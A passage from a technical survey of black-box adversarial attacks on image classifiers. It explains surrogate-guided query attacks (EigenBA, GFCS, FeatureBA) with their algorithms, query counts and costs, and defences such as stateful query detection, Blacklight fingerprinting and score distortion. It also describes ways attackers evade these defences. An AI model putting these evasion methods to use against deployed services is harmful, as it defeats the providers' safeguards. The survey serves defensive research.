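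∇ₓ f_y = J_sᵀ · ∇g̃

Here J_s contains the derivatives of the surrogate's features with respect to the pixel values, which the attacker can compute exactly by backpropagation. The attacker needs queries only to estimate ∇g̃, which has one number per feature. With 512 features and 150,528 pixel values, that means estimating 512 numbers instead of 150,528.

The attacker measures g̃ by changing the picture. A small pixel change δ moves the surrogate's features by J_s δ, and the target's new probability shows how g̃ responds. Some pixel changes move the features much further than others of the same length, so Zhou and colleagues look for the most effective ones. They take the change that moves the features furthest, then the one that moves them furthest in a perpendicular direction, and so on:

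maximise ‖J_s δᵢ‖ subject to ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε and (J_s δⱼ) · (J_s δᵢ) = 0 for all j < i

The solutions are the eigenvectors of J_sᵀJ_s with the largest eigenvalues, which gives the attack its name. Zhou and colleagues proved in a 2020 preprint that this choice is the best for an attacker who can test K feature directions and knows nothing about the direction of ∇g̃. For a pixel change of fixed length, the expected squared effect on the target's probability is proportional to the sum of the K eigenvalues, so using the K largest maximizes it.

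For example, a surrogate might have features h₁ = 2x₁ + 2x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂. The eigenvectors, scaled to length one, are q₁ = (0.71, 0.71) and q₂ = (0.71, −0.71). Moving the picture by q₁ changes the features by (2.83, 0), while moving it by q₂ changes them by (0, 1.41), so the attacker tests q₁ first.

The finished algorithm, EigenBA, saves queries by not measuring slopes. It subtracts a small multiple of q₁ from the picture and queries the target. If the probability of the correct class falls, it keeps the change. Otherwise it tries adding the same amount, and if that fails too, it leaves the picture unchanged. Each direction takes one or two queries. After K directions, the attacker recomputes J_s at the new picture and starts again.

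In the example, suppose the target's probability near the starting picture (0, 0) is 0.9 − 0.2h₁ + 0.1h₂, a formula the attacker doesn't know. Subtracting 0.1·q₁ raises the probability to 0.957, so the attacker adds 0.1·q₁ instead, which lowers it to 0.843. Subtracting 0.1·q₂ then lowers it to 0.829. This round takes three queries.

SimBA-DCT is a suitable baseline because it uses the same add-or-subtract procedure but takes its directions from a fixed set of wave patterns instead of a surrogate. The table gives success rates and the average number of queries per image, including failed attempts.

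| Target | Surrogate | Goal | EigenBA | SimBA-DCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-18, ImageNet | Any wrong label | 518 (98.6%) | 933 (98.6%) |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-18, ImageNet | Chosen label | 4,140 (80.6%) | 5,437 (81.3%) |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | ResNet-18, ImageNet | Any wrong label | 1,356 (95.7%) | 2,169 (93.5%) |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Any wrong label | 99 (99.8%) | 436 (99.4%) |
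| ResNet-50, WebVision | ResNet-18, ImageNet | Any wrong label | 861 (95.8%) | 1,068 (95.7%) |

The comparison slightly favors EigenBA in the three ImageNet rows, because SimBA-DCT changed the images less. The last two rows are more surprising, because the surrogate was trained on different classes from the target. EigenBA can handle this because it discards the surrogate's final layers and never uses its labels. The reduction in queries was large between CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, which contain similar images, but only 19% on WebVision, a collection of web images.

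A poor surrogate can be worse than none. Zhou and colleagues used a copy of the target as the surrogate and set a random share of its parameters to zero. With 30% set to zero, the attack took 195 queries on average, compared with 440 for SimBA-DCT, which uses no surrogate, in the same test. With half set to zero, it took 700 and its success rate fell to 92.1%. With the unmodified copy, the attack still took 88 queries, although an attacker who knew it was a copy could have run PGD on it without querying the target.

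### Whose features the attack uses

EigenBA takes its features from the surrogate. It writes the target as g̃(h_s(x)), a working assumption that is false whenever two images have the same surrogate features but get different scores from the target. Because the attack tests every change on the target, a wrong assumption wastes queries but can't produce a false success.

The queries also give the attacker no specific information about the target's own features. Networks A and B from the earlier example have different features but give the same answer to every query, so EigenBA would send both the same queries and produce the same image. The attack optimizes the target's probability for one class, which is an output loss, and uses the surrogate's features only to choose which perturbations to try.

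### GFCS

Gradient First, Coimage Second (GFCS), the method of Lord and colleagues, uses the whole surrogate, including its class scores. At each step the attacker computes the gradient of the margin loss on the surrogate, scales it to a fixed length, and tries moving the picture along it. If the target's margin loss improves, the attacker keeps the change. If not, they try the opposite direction, and then the gradients of any other surrogates.

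When every surrogate gradient fails, the attacker falls back on random combinations of the surrogate's class-score gradients:

d = ∇ₓ( w · f_s(x) ), scaled to length one

Each number in w is a random value between −1 and 1. These combinations stay within the coimage described earlier, the small set of input directions to which a network responds when treated as linear. As soon as one of them improves the target's loss, the attacker returns to the plain gradient.

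Lord and colleagues attacked 2,000 ImageNet pictures per target model, using ResNet-152 as the only surrogate. They limited the overall size of the perturbation, which allowed a typical change of about 8 brightness levels per pixel value. The goal was to make the target model give any wrong label.

| Target | GFCS, median queries | GFCS, success | Gradient only, success | Random combinations only, median queries |
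|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 6 | 99.9% | 58.6% | 15 |
| ResNet-50 | 4 | 99.9% | 75.9% | 11 |
| Inception-v3 | 18 | 98.6% | 38.3% | 36 |

The gradient provides most of the speed, while the fallback provides most of the reliability. Extra surrogates reduce the need for the fallback. With four surrogates, the gradients alone succeeded on 80.2% of pictures against Inception-v3, and the full method's median fell to 9 queries. Targeted attacks still used the fallback at least once on more than half of the pictures.

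Lord and colleagues also ran Square Attack, which uses no surrogate. When only a few queries were allowed, GFCS fooled the targets on more pictures than Square Attack did. To find out what the surrogate contributes, they replaced it with a fixed list of directions taken from the gradients of many other pictures. This did about as well as SimBA-DCT's wave patterns and far worse than GFCS, so the useful information is apparently specific to the picture under attack.

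### Surrogate features with labels alone

EigenBA and GFCS need scores. For services that return only labels, *FeatureBA* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) combines queries with a feature loss much like FIA's. It computes the importance weights by randomly masking the surrogate's hidden activations, whereas FIA masks the image.

The attacker minimises the loss on the surrogate and sends the finished picture to the target. If the target still labels it correctly, the attacker chooses a different layer, number of masks or masking rate and computes a new picture. Each query tests one complete transfer attack, and the attacker uses the answer only to decide whether to stop.

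With ResNet-18 as the surrogate and a bound of 20 brightness levels, FeatureBA took an average of 7 queries on VGG-16, 45 on ResNet-152 and 71 on DenseNet-201. Boundary Attack, an early label-only method without a surrogate, took between 7,000 and 10,500 on the same three networks. Li, Tan and colleagues report up to 99.73% fewer queries than SurFree, a newer method, but that figure uses SurFree's 5,000-query limit as its query count. SurFree did better when the bound was on overall perturbation size, but it still took more queries than FeatureBA. At the tightest of these bounds on ResNet-152, SurFree averaged 1,854 queries and FeatureBA averaged 48.

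These averages cover 100 successful attacks per target and are reported without a success rate, so they may leave out pictures on which FeatureBA ran out of settings to try. All seven target classifiers were convolutional, like the surrogate, and Li, Tan and colleagues expect the attack to work less well against very different architectures.

The importance weights seem to have little effect on the number of queries. Without them, the average rose only from 7.2 to 8.7 on VGG-16 and from 70.9 to 71.7 on DenseNet-201. Most of the reduction in queries probably comes from submitting several transfer attacks instead of one. An attacker might do as well by retrying with an output loss, but the experiments did not test this.

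### Three routes compared

| | Queries only | Surrogate only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The target's scores or labels | Full access to a similar model | Both of these |
| Queries per input | Median of 31 (Square Attack, any wrong label) to 11,550 (NES, chosen label) with scores; often thousands with labels | None during the attack; thousands beforehand if the attacker trains the surrogate on the target's labels | Median of 4 to 18 (GFCS); average of 99 to 4,140 (EigenBA); average of 3 to 152 with labels (FeatureBA) |
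| Can the attacker confirm success? | Yes, for the label | Only by submitting the finished picture | Yes, for the label |
| Is a feature loss possible? | No, unless the service returns features or similarities | Yes, on the surrogate's features | Yes, on the surrogate's features |
| Main way of failing | The service limits or detects the queries, or distorts the scores | The picture fools the surrogate but not the target | A poor surrogate wastes queries, and the service may detect them |

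The query counts come from different targets and perturbation limits, so they show only rough differences between the routes.

An attacker who has a surrogate and can query the target has little reason to use only one of them to cause a wrong label, but queries add less when the goal is to minimize a feature loss. The attacker can compute images that match a guide image at several layers of the surrogate, submit each one to the target, and see which get the guide's label. If a detector protects the target, its output shows which images also passed. Neither the label nor the detector's output shows how close the target's features for an image came to its features for the guide.

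These attacks are rarely too expensive to run. At the Clarifai price quoted earlier, $2.40 per 1,000 queries, a median GFCS attack on Inception-v3 costs about four cents and an average targeted EigenBA attack costs about $10. The number of queries matters more than the price because the service can look for patterns in the queries.

### Detecting runs of similar queries

Query attacks send many versions of the same picture, which ordinary customers rarely do. Chen, Carlini and Wagner use this to catch an attacker before the attack succeeds (*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, 2019). The service stores each user's recent queries and computes the average distance from each new picture to the most similar stored ones. It flags the user if that distance is too small.

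Chen, Carlini and Wagner train a small network to give similar-looking pictures similar codes, then compare the codes rather than the raw pixels, because a slight shift or rotation changes many pixels at once. They set the threshold so that the service would flag 0.1% of ordinary training pictures if the pictures arrived in random order. After a detection, the service cancels the account and clears its stored queries, so they measure the difficulty of an attack by the number of accounts the attacker has to open.

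*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) replaces the trained network with fingerprints. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, slides a window of 20 or 50 values across the picture, and computes a hash, a short scrambled code, at each position. It keeps 50 of the hashes as the fingerprint and flags a picture that shares more than 25 of them with any earlier query. With the 20-value window, a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,053 positions, and changing one pixel value affects at most 20 of them, so slightly different pictures share most of their hashes. Matching a query against 100,000 stored fingerprints takes a few milliseconds, so the service can compare queries from all its users.

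Li, Shan and colleagues tested both defences on CIFAR-10. The attackers had many accounts and continued after each detection, up to 100,000 queries.

| Attack | Queries before detection, stateful / Blacklight | Share of queries flagged, stateful / Blacklight | Attack success, stateful / Blacklight |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES with scores | 52 / 2 | 1.8% / 98.4% | 97% / 0% |
| NES with labels | 52 / 2 | 1.3% / 98.4% | 85% / 0% |
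| Boundary Attack | 54 / 28 | 1.0% / 68.8% | 82% / 0% |
| HopSkipJump (labels) | 52 / 6 | 1.7% / 96.4% | 100% / 0% |

Stateful detection looks weaker here than it was designed to be, because it relies on banning accounts and these attackers had plenty. The median score-based NES attack took 1,961 queries, so at one detection every 52 queries it would use up about 38 accounts. That is an obstacle if each account needs a new phone number or credit card.

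Neither test included an attack guided by a surrogate. If stateful detection also needed 52 queries on ImageNet, a typical GFCS attack would finish before it was detected. Blacklight reacts sooner, often at the second similar picture, but GFCS succeeds on some pictures within its first few queries. The closest evidence comes from an artificial attack in which Li, Shan and colleagues supplied the exact gradient at every query. Blacklight detected 81% of these attacks when they imitated PGD, and all of the attacks that had to estimate a direction themselves.

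Blacklight also detected every successful attack when attackers added noise to their queries or shifted and rotated them. However, the service clears the stored fingerprints every day or two, so Blacklight can miss similarities between queries sent far enough apart.

### Distorting the scores

A service can also make its scores misleading. *Random Logit Scaling* multiplies all the logits by a new random number for each query. In the bagel example from the first section, the logits are 2, 1 and 0, and the probability of "bagel" is 0.67. The service reports 0.51 if the random number is 0.5, and 0.99995 if it is 10. The label is still "bagel", but an attacker who compares two scores can no longer tell whether the picture or the random number caused the difference.

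On an ImageNet ResNet-50, this reduced the success rate of NES from 99.3% to 56.9%, of Square Attack from 100% to 48.5%, and of SignHunter from 100% to 21.4%. Accuracy stayed the same, but honest customers get less reliable probabilities. On CIFAR-10, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy grew from 2.7% to about 4.5%.

An attacker can weaken a randomised defence by repeating a query and averaging the answers. With ten repeats per step, Square Attack's success rate on a CIFAR-10 network rose from 36% to 43%, or from 40% to 55% when the defence used a narrower range of random numbers. But repeated queries make the attack easier to detect.

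Other defences distort the scores according to a fixed rule, so averaging can't remove the distortion. One of these, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), makes the observed loss rise when the true loss falls. Attackers who suspect this can reverse direction. *Dashed Line Defense* tested one version of AAA on a WideResNet-50. Accuracy under Square Attack was 73.4%, but it fell to 22.2% when the attack switched direction whenever it got stuck.

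Dashed Line Defense instead divides the loss into many narrow bands, alternating between bands where the observed loss moves with the true loss and bands where it moves against it. Accuracy stayed at 72.3% under the ordinary attack and 71.9% under the reversing one. The most damaging of the four tactics tested, which sometimes accepts a step that looks worse, reduced accuracy to 60.9%. But this tactic is a weak attack, since it reduced an undefended network's accuracy only to 58.1%, while ordinary Square Attack reduced it to 1.6%. A better adaptive attack could well do more damage.

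The newest proposal, *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, uses the defended model's own gradients to choose which probabilities to return. The gradient an attacker would infer from them points as far as possible from the true one, while the top label stays the same and the total change to the probabilities is limited.

These score-distorting defences preserve the label, so they do not protect against attacks that use only labels. FeatureBA is one such attack, and it needs so few queries that an attacker would lose little by doing without scores. GFCS and EigenBA use scores to decide which changes to keep, but they take their directions from the surrogate, so the defences do not distort those directions. *Random Logit Scaling* and *Dashed Line Defense* tested only attacks without a surrogate, so it is unknown how much their defences would slow GFCS and EigenBA.

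### Attacks that send no queries while they are being computed

A transfer attack gives both kinds of defence almost no queries to act on, because the attacker does all the computation on the surrogate and sends the target one image, once. A detector that looks for similar queries has nothing to compare that image with. Chen, Carlini and Wagner state that their method cannot detect such attacks by definition, and Li, Shan and colleagues also leave them to other defences.

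Distorting the target's scores doesn't stop this attack, because the attacker never reads them. The defences keep the target's top label by design, so any picture the target would mislabel without the defence gets the same wrong label with it.

Both groups suggest adding ensemble adversarial training, which trains the target on adversarial examples computed on other models. This changes the target's output for the adversarial image, so it doesn't depend on detecting the attack in progress. The protection is only partial. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the best of the transfer attacks compared earlier still succeeded 82% of the time against five defences.
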